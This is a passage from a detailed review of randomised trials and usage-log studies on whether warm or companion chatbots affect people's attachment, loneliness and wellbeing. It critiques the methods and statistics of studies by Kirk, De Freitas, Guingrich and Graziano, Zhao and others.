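Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and somewhat faster among people with warm models, although the evidence for that extra rise is weak (p = 0.045). Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The statement meant something different by then, since in earlier weeks they only had to wait a weekend for a new conversation. Some people may also have been sorry to lose a routine or a source of income. That could explain the rise across conditions, but not why people with warm chatbots were sadder than people with cold ones.

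A good friendship or marriage would probably also bring growing attachment and fading novelty. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that a healthy relationship brings a growing sense of being understood. In their trial that sense declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warm models. Their answer is reasonable but incomplete, because people still got something from the warm models. They felt considerably more understood than people with cold models throughout the month.

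### Wanting more AI in general

The 5.8-point rise was in people's wish for future companionship from AI in general, not just from the chatbot in the trial, which suggests that a month with one warm product could make people more open to other AI products. Emotional topics had a slightly larger effect, raising the wish by 7.4 points compared with political topics. Among people who had only a single session, neither warmth nor topic made a clear difference a month later.

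Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in a 28-day study with OpenAI that matches the ChatGPT trial in size and design. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI for discussing personal issues, but only when the conversations became personal. In their shorter experiments, five minutes of emotional support from an AI made people more willing to choose an AI again, even if they had originally asked for a human. But they measured that willingness straight after the conversation. Together with the single-session results from the UK, this suggests that the effect of one conversation soon fades and that repetition makes it last.

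These are stated intentions, and nobody checked whether participants acted on them. The one behavioural test gave a less clear result. On the last day, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned nothing. Overall, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had only one session. Those who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points against 35.9), so the weekly rating seems to measure something that influences behaviour.

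But people who used warm models were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people who used cold ones. Goodbyes were unexpectedly common at the coldest setting, possibly because participants were curious about how such a chatbot would respond. Afterwards, 16% of them felt worse, compared with 2% to 4% at the other settings.

Stronger evidence of wanting comes from people who use companion products by choice. AISI studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a companion service, during outages. In one outage, people posted at more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and many posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. The posts can't show how common such reactions are, but they show that some people react far more strongly than a 6-point difference between group averages would suggest.

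### Topic and memory

Emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of warmth. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This appears to conflict with the ChatGPT trial, in which personal topics did not make people more dependent.

The difference is at least partly due to the questions each trial asked. The UK trial's reliance score includes whether people had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week. People are more likely to have something to act on after discussing a quarrel with a sister than after debating rail ownership. The ChatGPT trial's questionnaire asked about longing and lost autonomy. The UK trial's measure of separation distress is closer to that, and Kirk and colleagues found no clear effect of topic on it in an earlier version of their paper.

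Giving the chatbot memory made little difference to participants' attachment or wellbeing, although they noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among those whose chatbot did not. Even without memory, warm models seemed to remember more than cold ones did. A friendly manner may have given people much of the feeling of being known that memory was supposed to provide.

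### Why moderate warmth had the largest effects

Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a warmth strength of +0.5 and lower at +1, the strongest setting, which seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human, and suggest that a chatbot can claim more lived experience and show more emotion than users accept from a machine.

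The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the researchers tested only five strengths. They drew a smooth curve through the results, but the true peak could lie anywhere between the unaltered model and the strongest setting.

To place existing products on this scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28. Kirk and colleagues describe this as closest to the dose that produced the most attachment, 0.5, but it is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0. The comparison also assumes that two models with the same score have the same effect on people, which the trial didn't test.

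People most enjoyed the setting that also produced the most attachment. A company that follows its users' preferences would therefore avoid an absurdly affectionate chatbot but could end up close to the one that produces the most attachment, and its developers could not spot this problem from user ratings.

A month with a warm model raised agreement that AI is conscious, or has feelings, by about 5 points compared with a month with a cold one, though most participants still didn't believe it. This effect kept growing up to the strongest setting, so a chatbot can apparently become too effusive for people to enjoy talking to and still persuade them that it might have an inner life.

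### Wellbeing after a month

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before the trial and at the end. These covered more than the questionnaires in the ChatGPT trial, which left out depression. Many of the answers overlapped, so the researchers combined them into an emotional health score, based mainly on mood, anxiety and wellbeing, and a social health score, based mainly on loneliness and contact with others.

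Warmth had no detectable effect on either score. In an earlier version of the paper, the 95% confidence intervals for both effects lay between −0.10 and +0.13 standard deviations. If the current estimates are about as precise, four weeks with a warm chatbot is unlikely to have a large average benefit or harm.

People felt better right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, by about 3 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. The result supports Anthropic's caution about treating a more cheerful tone within a conversation as a lasting benefit.

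The topic did affect emotional health. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated government policy. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who discussed emotional matters would have the worse score about 52% of the time. The difference is far too small to matter to an individual, but it is striking that talking about their problems did not help people more than debating policy.

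Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit rather than direct harm, based on a comparison with people who had only one session. After a month, the political group had better emotional health than the single-session group, while the emotional group had about the same. If emotional conversations were harmful in themselves, the emotional group should have ended up worse off than the single-session group.

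This argument is weaker than the rest of the trial because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a single session or a month of sessions. The two groups came from the same pool and the analysis adjusted for their starting scores, but they may have differed in other ways. The month-long group also had a short paid task every weekday, which the single-session group did not.

If the daily task itself does people good by giving the day some structure, both month-long groups should improve. If the emotional group didn't, something about its conversations must have cancelled the gain, perhaps dwelling on a problem every day. Emotional conversations would then be mildly harmful, and the comparison with the single-session group would look the same. The random assignment of topics shows that emotional conversations left people slightly worse off than political ones, but not whether the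 emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good.

These findings don't apply directly to therapy, because the chatbot was a general model with a modified personality and was not trained to treat anxiety or depression.

### The dependency profile

One group average can rise while another falls without any one person following both trends. To look for people who liked the chatbot less while wanting it more, Kirk and colleagues estimated one slope for each participant's liking from session to session and another for their separation distress from week to week. They then sorted participants by whether each slope was positive or negative.

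| Liking | Separation distress | The researchers' name | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Aligned engagement | 45% |
| Down | Down | Aligned disengagement | 19% |
| Up | Down | Decoupled satiation | 13% |
| Down | Up | Decoupled dependency | 23% |

The current version of the paper puts the last group at 23.0%. (The other shares come from an earlier version, in which it was 23.4%.)

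The name "dependency profile" suggests something more serious than the method can detect. The method considers only the direction of each slope, not its size or the person's starting level. A woman whose rating of the chatbot slips from 80 to 78, and whose sadness at the end of the week goes from 4 to 7 out of 100, fits the profile. So would a man whose sadness rose from 10 to 90. The profile doesn't require the kinds of signs a clinician would look for, such as distress, loss of control or damage to the rest of a person's life.

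Sadness also rose for most participants, largely because of the final week, so anyone whose interest in the chatbot faded a little was likely to end up in this group. In the earlier version's figures, sadness rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 43%. If the two were unrelated, 29% of participants would have had both. The actual share, 23%, is lower, so liking and wanting moved together more often than chance would predict. The 23% is therefore not a sound estimate of how many people are becoming dependent on chatbots.

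The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful. The researchers express it as the number of people who must be exposed for one more of them to show the profile, which is

$$\frac{1}{\text{share among exposed} - \text{share among unexposed}}$$

People given warm models and people given cold ones differed by a little over four percentage points, or one person in 23. The difference between emotional and political topics was the same size. People who had both a warm model and emotional topics differed from people who had neither by about nine points, or one person in 11. Nine is roughly four plus four, so the two influences seem to add together without making each other stronger.

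These estimates are imprecise. With about 800 people each in the warm and cold groups, the margin of error on a difference of four points is about four points. The true figure could be one extra case in 12 people or one in several hundred. The estimate for warmth and emotional topics together is firmer, with a plausible range from about one in 7 to one in 30. The earlier version of the paper gave one extra case in 20, 28 and 12 people for the same three comparisons, well within this uncertainty.

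Some of the extra cases of "dependency" may also be novelty wearing off. Ratings of warm models started high and fell, while ratings of cold models started low and rose. Liking would therefore have fallen for more people with warm models even if warmth had no effect on how their sadness changed.

### A small model and compulsory sessions

The researchers needed access to the model's activations, so they had to use one they could download. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which was already far smaller than the leading systems at the time of the trial, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. A more capable model might express warmth more convincingly, and people could then tolerate more of it. The preference for moderate over strong warmth may therefore be partly specific to this model.

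The fixed schedule made the comparisons fair, but it also removed the behaviour that matters most in emotional reliance, which is choosing when and how much to use the chatbot. Participants couldn't talk to it at two in the morning or for three hours at a stretch, and they spent at most about three and a half hours with it over the whole month. They also couldn't stop using it without leaving the study, as many people would in ordinary life when their interest faded. The trial can show that a warm manner increases sadness at parting, but not whether that sadness would lead anyone to use a chatbot more.

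The researchers also tested whether some people were especially susceptible. In the earlier version of the paper, lonelier participants and heavy users of AI were among those who responded more strongly to the chatbots. But across 104 statistical tests, the researchers found no group that was more sensitive to warm models or emotional topics specifically. Detecting such differences takes many more people than detecting an average effect, so the trial could have missed them. The result tentatively suggests that a lonely person may become attached to a fairly businesslike chatbot too, and that making chatbots colder would not by itself protect the people most at risk.

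## Trials with a comparison group that did not use a companion chatbot

Neither the ChatGPT trial nor the UK trial had a group that never used a chatbot, so neither can show how lonely people would have been without one. A comparison group provides an estimate of that, and the effect of the chatbot is then

$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{chatbot}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

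Loneliness ratings can fall even when people don't use a chatbot. In one of the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), 362 people only rated their loneliness once a day for a week. Their average fell from 37.1 on the second day to 33.1 on the fifth, on a 100-point scale. Without this group, the researchers might have credited a similar fall among chatbot users to the chatbot. They suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as a form of care.

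The result also depends on what the comparison group does. In a single-session experiment by the same team, people who talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes became 6.8 points less lonely. Those who spent the time alone with no device became 4.9 points lonelier, while those who watched YouTube became 3.1 points less lonely. The chatbot's advantage was 11.7 points over being alone with no device but only 3.7 over YouTube. It had no advantage over talking to a stranger, which reduced loneliness by 7.1 points.

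### Three weeks of Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults, recruited online, to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle. Replika users could talk about whatever they liked. Both groups did their assigned activity for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days and submitted time-stamped screenshots as proof.

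Of the 155 people who finished, 78 used Replika and 77 played word games. They did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, for a total of at least three hours and 18 minutes over the three weeks.

The researchers measured loneliness with 20 questions and social health with 18 questions about friendships, family and a sense of belonging. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure. They also gave similar ratings of how much their task had helped or harmed their relationships.

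This is good evidence against a large average effect in either direction. But the trial had so few people that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That is roughly twice the smallest difference between voice and text that the ChatGPT trial could reliably detect.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. After one week, Replika users scored 1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people. That would be encouraging if it led Replika users to call their friends, but it could also mean that talking to Replika left them wanting company they didn't have. The questions asked only whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company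 at that moment, so the answers are consistent with both explanations.

In a survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who responded said they had continued playing, while 22% of the Replika users said they had continued chatting. Six of the 65 Replika users who responded were still using the app. Three weeks with a companion app therefore did not create a lasting habit for most of them.

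### Seeing the chatbot as human-like

Guingrich and Graziano also asked whether the effect of Replika depended on how human-like it seemed. Participants rated it on, for example, consciousness and the ability to feel pain or love. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like, and people who saw it as more human-like reported that it affected their relationships more.

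The researchers combined these links in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables acts through a third. The estimate is the strength of the first link multiplied by the strength of the second.

| Link | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| From wanting company to seeing the chatbot or game as human-like | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| From seeing it as human-like to reporting a social impact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
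| Both links multiplied | 0.16 | 0.02 |

For Replika, the combined figure accounts for about 57% of the relationship between wanting company and reporting an impact. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that seeing the chatbot as human-like is a key part of how it affects people's social lives.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison between Replika and word games, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to want company or to see Replika as human-like. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI may both think Replika has a mind and believe it helped. Someone who found the conversations helpful may also start to see Replika as more human-like, which would reverse the second link.

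The second link was just as strong for word games, which are unlikely to affect friendships by seeming human. Some people may give higher ratings on any questionnaire, whether it asks if a game has a mind or if it has benefits.

The reported impact is also the participants' own opinion. People who saw Replika as more human-like mostly thought it had helped their relationships, but their scores on the social health questionnaire were not significantly different. A better test would randomly vary how human-like the chatbot seems. The UK trial came close by varying the chatbot's warmth, which had no detectable effect on social health.

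### Five weeks of emotional conversation with general chatbots

General-purpose chatbots can also provide company if people deliberately use them for it. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), 89 people used ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks. The researchers asked them to discuss topics such as stress, health or relationships, or to try to befriend the chatbot. A comparison group of 60 people used the internet and AI as usual.

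Guingrich and Graziano describe the assignment to these two groups as random, but Chandra and colleagues don't clearly say so in the original paper. They write that they used stratified sampling to give each group a similar mix of genders, mental health conditions and previous AI use, and they mention random distribution only in connection with previous AI use. Stratified sampling doesn't account for traits that nobody measured, so the study is best treated as a controlled comparison that may not have been randomised.

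Attachment to AI rose by 61% in the group asked to use it socially and by 28% in the other group. These percentages make the change sound larger than it was, because moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale is a 100% increase even though the person still disagrees with the statement "I feel attached". By the end, 40% of the social users agreed that they felt attached. The groups also rated different things, since the social users rated their assigned chatbot and the others rated AI in general.

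Dependence on AI, including withdrawal and loss of control, did not rise significantly more among the social users than among the others. But 33% of the social users said AI was a primary source of mental health support, compared with 8% of the others. This fits the distinction between emotional use and emotional reliance. The researchers didn't track loneliness during the study, so the results can't show whether the conversations relieved it.

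### Relief straight after a conversation

The most favourable evidence comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who built a companion chatbot and instructed it to be caring and friendly. In their experiment, 314 people talked to it for 15 minutes every day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 points before the conversations and 30.7 afterwards. It fell significantly after every daily session, and the ratings afterwards were also lower overall than those of a comparison group that only rated its loneliness.

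The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. If it had built up, people should have arrived for their later conversations much less lonely than the comparison group. But their average loneliness score before the conversations was 36.6, within the comparison group's range of 33 to 37 on the days mentioned earlier. The abstract of the journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness". A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), also concludes that the benefits do not accumulate from one session to the next.

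The chatbot's manner affected how much loneliness fell. In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots built on the same model. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with the caring companion and by 2.1 points with an unemotional general assistant. It had not changed significantly with a chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, and the researchers think this is the main reason for its effect. But they didn't vary that feeling separately, so their explanation has the same weakness as the one about seeing Replika as human-like.

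People asked about loneliness before and after a conversation can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, so De Freitas and colleagues ran a further experiment with 713 people in which they asked only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those given a limited chatbot that declined to talk about anything personal. The earlier questions therefore can't explain the whole effect, but part of this gap could come from frustration with the limited chatbot.

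### Chatbots compared with human partners

In the single-session experiment, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a stranger did. The groups had only 54 and 46 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of several points. In a longer trial, the human partner did better.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial led by the university's Ruo-Ning Li. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Chatting with Sam was no more effective than writing in the journal.

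These results are compatible with the favourable ones because the researchers asked about different periods. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, and Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely or more connected if asked straight after a conversation. The questionnaire at the end of the two weeks measured whether that relief had led to a lasting improvement.

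Sam did worse even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students were more likely to respond with empathy when they were talking to a person, and Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Another possibility is that the students gained an acquaintance at their own university, who could meet them for lunch or introduce them to other people. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to keep in touch with their partner after the study.

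De Freitas objects that the human partners had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Meeting in person could have given the human pairs an advantage that texting alone would not. Sam's memory seems less likely to explain the result, since chatbot memory made little difference to attachment or wellbeing in the UK trial.

The students also couldn't choose their partner. Given what Shi and colleagues found about choice, Sam might have helped more if the students talking to it had preferred a chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, says that students have many opportunities to meet people and that chatbots could be more valuable to isolated older adults. Neither possibility would make a chatbot equal to a friend, but for someone with nobody to text, it may be more relevant to compare the chatbot with the journal.

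### Adding a chatbot and taking one away

A chatbot designed for a particular purpose may have more lasting benefits. De Freitas describes a six-week trial he co-authored with Cachia and colleagues, in which college students used a wellness-oriented AI companion. By the end, they were less lonely than students without the app and had better general wellbeing and a stronger sense of connection to their university. But the comparison group received nothing, so some of the benefit could come from having a new daily activity or expecting it to help. That explanation is less likely for any differences found in Li's trial, where the comparison group kept a journal, or in the Replika trial, where it played word games.

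Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. The one-day group served as the comparison. Because both groups had agreed to give up AI, they should differ less in dropout and expectations than if the comparison group had given up nothing.

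People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than other participants by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported more in-person contact. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing.

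This doesn't necessarily conflict with the lack of an effect in the Replika trial, which was too small to detect a difference of 0.10. The two trials also changed different behaviors. Ten minutes with Replika might replace ten minutes of browsing, while an established ChatGPT habit might replace the contact people have when they ask others for small bits of help. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

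### Ordinary doses and heavy use

| Trial | Chatbot and length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Caring companion, 15 minutes a day for 7 days | Daily rating only | Lower straight after conversations |
| Li's trial, described by UBC | Supportive AI friend, daily for 2 weeks | Human partner or journal | Same as journal; lower only with human partner |
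| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Chandra and colleagues | General chatbots, 10 minutes a day for 5 weeks | Usual internet and AI use | Not tracked |
| Cachia's trial, described by De Freitas | Wellness companion for 6 weeks | No app | Lower with the app |
| Zhao and colleagues | No AI assistants for 2 weeks | No AI assistants for 1 day | Lower without AI |

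The timing of the questions and the choice of comparison seem to matter more than the length of the trial. Chatbots look best when researchers ask straight after a conversation or give the comparison group nothing to do, and worse when they ask weeks later and give that group another activity. Length doesn't explain the pattern, since the favourable results come from both the shortest trial and one of the longest.

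None of these trials assigned anyone to spend hours a day with a chatbot, so their results don't rule out harm from heavy use. The Replika result would be unsurprising even if the link between time and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial were entirely causal. At the rate estimated in the ChatGPT trial, ten more minutes a day would raise loneliness by about 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that would be about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the smallest effect the Replika trial could reliably detect.

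The trial by Zhao and colleagues is a more direct test because its participants had chosen how much to use AI. If long daily use made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. The researchers found no sign that they did, which is some evidence against long use causing loneliness. But participants estimated their own daily use, and most used AI mainly for work or other practical tasks. They also had to be willing to give up AI for \$40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who would find it hardest to stop.

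## How rare conversations and risky heavy use can both be true

Perhaps only a few people would struggle to give up a chatbot, but a small group could account for a large share of a service's emotional conversations without making such conversations much more common overall. Four other explanations could help reconcile the log figures with the heavy-use result. The percentage of conversations that are emotional differs from the percentage of people who have them. Reliance may grow through conversations that aren't classified as emotional. The logs leave out companion apps. Lonely people may also use chatbots more.

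### Concentration among a few users

Suppose a chatbot service has 1,000 users, and ten of them use it far more than the rest.

| | Users | Conversations each per month | Total conversations | Affective share | Affective conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 990 | 20 | 19,800 | 1.5% | 297 |
| Heavy users | 10 | 60 | 600 | 50% | 300 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 20,400 | 2.9% | 597 |

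The total matches Anthropic's figure for Claude, but 1% of users have half of the affective conversations. Each of these heavy users has 30 a month, about 100 times the average for other users.

Suppose a second service has no heavy users. All 1,000 people have about 20 conversations a month, and each conversation has a 2.9% chance of being affective. The headline figure is again 2.9%, so a reader who sees only that figure can't tell the two services apart. But in the second service, the typical person has an affective conversation about every seven weeks, and probably nobody relies on the chatbot emotionally.

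Averages can hide harm in the same way. If each of the ten heavy users became a full point lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4, a drastic change, the average for all 1,000 people would rise by only 0.01. A trial that recruited 981 of these users at random would include about ten heavy users, or three or four in each of three groups. It would very probably find no difference between the groups.

ChatGPT's logs show this kind of concentration. Phang and colleagues found that, for most labels, only the top tenth of English-speaking heavy voice users triggered the label regularly. The four-week trial supports another assumption in the example, that the most emotional users are also among the heaviest. Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT showed affective cues in more of their conversations, and total time predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor the researchers found.

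The top 1% of users could account for more or less than half of emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues ranked people within a group that OpenAI had picked for heavy use, so their curves don't show this share for ChatGPT as a whole. Anthropic did not analyse Claude conversations by user.

### Percentages of conversations and of people

If ordinary users' affective conversations were spread among them at random, about 27% of people on the service with ten heavy users would have at least one in a month, compared with about 45% on the service without heavy users. The share of users who have affective conversations can therefore be lower on a service where there is more reliance.

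Surveys report the share of people who use AI in a given way, and some of the largest figures come from surveys of young people. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault also writes that 33% "said they had an AI companion", which is a stronger claim, because someone who once told a chatbot about a bad day may have used it as a companion without having one.

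About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. If both percentages cover the same people, at most 7% could have used AI as a companion without having such a friendship. The other companion users, at least 26% of respondents and nearly four in five of the group, had one. Most young people who try AI for company evidently don't do it for lack of friends.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers two surveys of American children. Common Sense Media, an online safety group, found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. That figure includes children who only asked for homework help, so it doesn't measure emotional use. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely,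 anxious or overwhelmed. This broad category would cover, for example, a 15-year-old in Texas who told NPR he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts emotional or social use of AI at 27% among US adults who use the internet.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Figure |
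|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2025 estimate | Weekly ChatGPT users with signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations that are affective | 2.9% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults who used AI for company or support daily | 4% |
| Kirk and colleagues | The same adults, at least once in the past year | 33% |
| Gallup, described by Gault | People aged 15 to 22 who had used AI as a companion | 33% |
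| Common Sense Media, described by NPR | US children aged 9 to 12 who had used a chatbot for any purpose | Nearly half |

The two figures from Kirk and colleagues describe the same people, but the percentage for "in the past year" is eight times the percentage for "daily". The surveys of young people also include under-18s, whom Anthropic's logs and OpenAI's count of message topics exclude.

A conversation share of 2.9% is compatible with a user share of 33%. If every conversation had a 2.9% chance of being affective, a third of users would have had at least one after 14 conversations, and 95% after 100. Regular users can easily have 100 conversations in a year, so a yearly figure of 33% is lower than we would expect if affective conversations were spread evenly among users. It fits better with a pattern in which some people have many emotional conversations and most have none. This evidence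 is weak, though, because the UK sample includes people who rarely use AI, and someone who asked how to handle a difficult colleague may not have thought of it as emotional support.

### Reliance without emotional talk

Suppose ten more people join the service that has heavy users, and each chats about football 60 times a month to avoid sitting in silence. The number of people relying on the chatbot doubles to 20, but the affective share of conversations falls from 2.93% to 2.84% because the 600 added conversations don't look emotional.

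The ChatGPT trial offers some evidence that heavy use involves this sort of casual talk. Phang and colleagues had one model summarise each conversation in a sentence and another assign the summary to one of 15 topics. Among participants free to choose what they talked about, the main topic whose share grew with use was casual conversation and small talk, which was a separate category from emotional support.

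This doesn't show that small talk makes people dependent. Someone who already wanted company would probably both chat more and stay longer.

The trial's result on non-personal conversations seems more direct. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues linked topics such as budgeting with more emotional dependence among people who used the chatbot for longer (p = 0.006). If an hour of budgeting advice caused more dependence than an hour of unguided talk, researchers who searched usage logs for emotional conversations would miss the effect.

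But the evidence is weak, because participants chose how long to talk, and Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of topic in the later version. If there were no real effects, 32 independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 17% of the time. If the analysis counted each person five times, the correct p-value would be about 0.2, which is not statistically significant.

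The trial by Zhao and colleagues provides better support. Participants became slightly less lonely after giving up AI, which most had used mainly for productivity, though loneliness isn't the same as reliance.

### Apps built for companionship

The best-known figures from usage logs come from general assistants, and Anthropic warns that platforms built for roleplay or companionship may show very different patterns. Most conversations on such a platform might count as affective, and a typical user might resemble the heavy users in the example.

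Researchers at Stanford studied more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service where people design characters and talk to them. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), people with small social networks who used it for companionship had poorer wellbeing. The finding is concerning because these are the users a companion might seem most likely to help. But people with few friends tend to be worse off whether or not they use an app, and those who turn to one for company may be the unhappiest among them. The most informative study would compare people with equally few friends, some of whom were randomly given the app.

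It's also unclear how many people the logs of general assistants miss. Kirk and colleagues note that services offering companions have attracted hundreds of millions of users in total, and cite reports of companionship use as high as 70% among US teenagers. Yet fewer than 2% of the adults in their UK sample had used a dedicated companion for company or support in the past year. The user totals may include people who tried a service once, and users of Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot inside an app that people mostly open for other reasons. Teenagers may also use companions far more than adults do.

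Companion apps can't explain the apparent conflict within OpenAI's own research, because the logs in which emotional engagement was rare and the trial in which heavier users fared worse both involved ChatGPT. The apps do matter for estimating how much emotional reliance exists across all chatbots. A person who spends two hours a day with a companion spends about 23 times as long with it as the average trial participant spent with ChatGPT, so even a small number of such people could account for many hours of use.

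### Whether loneliness comes first

Suppose that at the end of the month, the ten heavy users in the first example average 2.8 on the loneliness scale and everyone else averages 2.0. The heavy users might have started at 2.8, so that the whole difference is due to selection. They might have started at 2.0 and become lonelier because of the chatbot. Or they might have started at 2.5 and risen by 0.3 because of it. The logs and an end-of-month survey would look the same in all three cases.

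A sceptic can make a strong case for the first possibility. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot that always answers, and fewer people to spend time with instead. In the ChatGPT trial, participants who started out lonelier showed more affective cues in their conversations. In the 12-month study *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The JED Foundation found that students who turned to AI in emotional distress were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts, and some of that history presumably began before they first used a chatbot.

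The sceptic can add that researchers mostly did not find harm when they randomly assigned people to conditions in the ChatGPT trial and the Replika trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Voice also seemed to cause emotional conversation until random assignment suggested that people inclined to such conversation were choosing voice. The link between harm and time spent could disappear in the same way.

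The sceptic's case is strong enough that the heavy-use link shouldn't be treated as an estimate of harm. But it doesn't show that the harm is zero, because none of these trials assigned people to long daily use. The link between use and later loneliness also remained after Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start. If selection alone explains that link, it must involve some difference between users that the questionnaires didn't capture.

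Longer studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. In the 12-month study, people who increased their use of chatbots for company also felt more emotionally isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The order of events makes it less likely that loneliness alone explains the link, but a third factor could still cause both. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest young people in worse mental health seek help from AI, which may then make their problems worse. In a Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not determine which led to the other.

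### Evidence that design also matters

In the UK trial, people assigned to warm chatbots became more attached than people assigned to cold ones, which selection can't readily explain. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, the warm group also placed their chatbots about 14 points closer to "friend" than the cold group did, although the average participant still considered the chatbot more of a tool. Most of this difference seems to have formed within the first week, since it did not change significantly afterwards.

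The randomised evidence counts against the claim that attachment merely reflects who uses chatbots. That explanation could still hold for loneliness, since warmth had no detectable effect on wellbeing, so the evidence doesn't settle whether heavy use makes people lonelier.

A chatbot's design might also affect who becomes a heavy user. In the ChatGPT trial, the condition with the engaging voice and no set topic had more participants in the top tenth of users by total time than any other condition. Participants were randomly assigned to conditions, so their preferences don't explain the difference. But the top tenth contained only about 98 people, an average of 11 from each of the nine conditions, and one condition will usually come first by chance. Participants with the engaging voice and no set topic were also significantly more likely to make small talk.

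In the UK trial, participants who were sadder when their conversations ended wanted more AI companionship in future, and this relationship was somewhat stronger for warm models. A chatbot's engaging manner might therefore lead to more casual conversation, then to attachment, and then to heavier use, but no trial has followed people through all of these steps.

### How the five explanations compare

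| Explanation | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Good among heavy voice users of ChatGPT; not measured across all users | Logs in which the top 1% of users have only about 1% of emotional conversations |
| Units | Certain as arithmetic, though the surveys also differ in wording and population | Nothing, but a user share that matched the conversation share would make it unimportant |
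| Content | Suggestive; the result on non-personal topics is weak | Heavy users with purely practical conversations who are no more dependent than light users |
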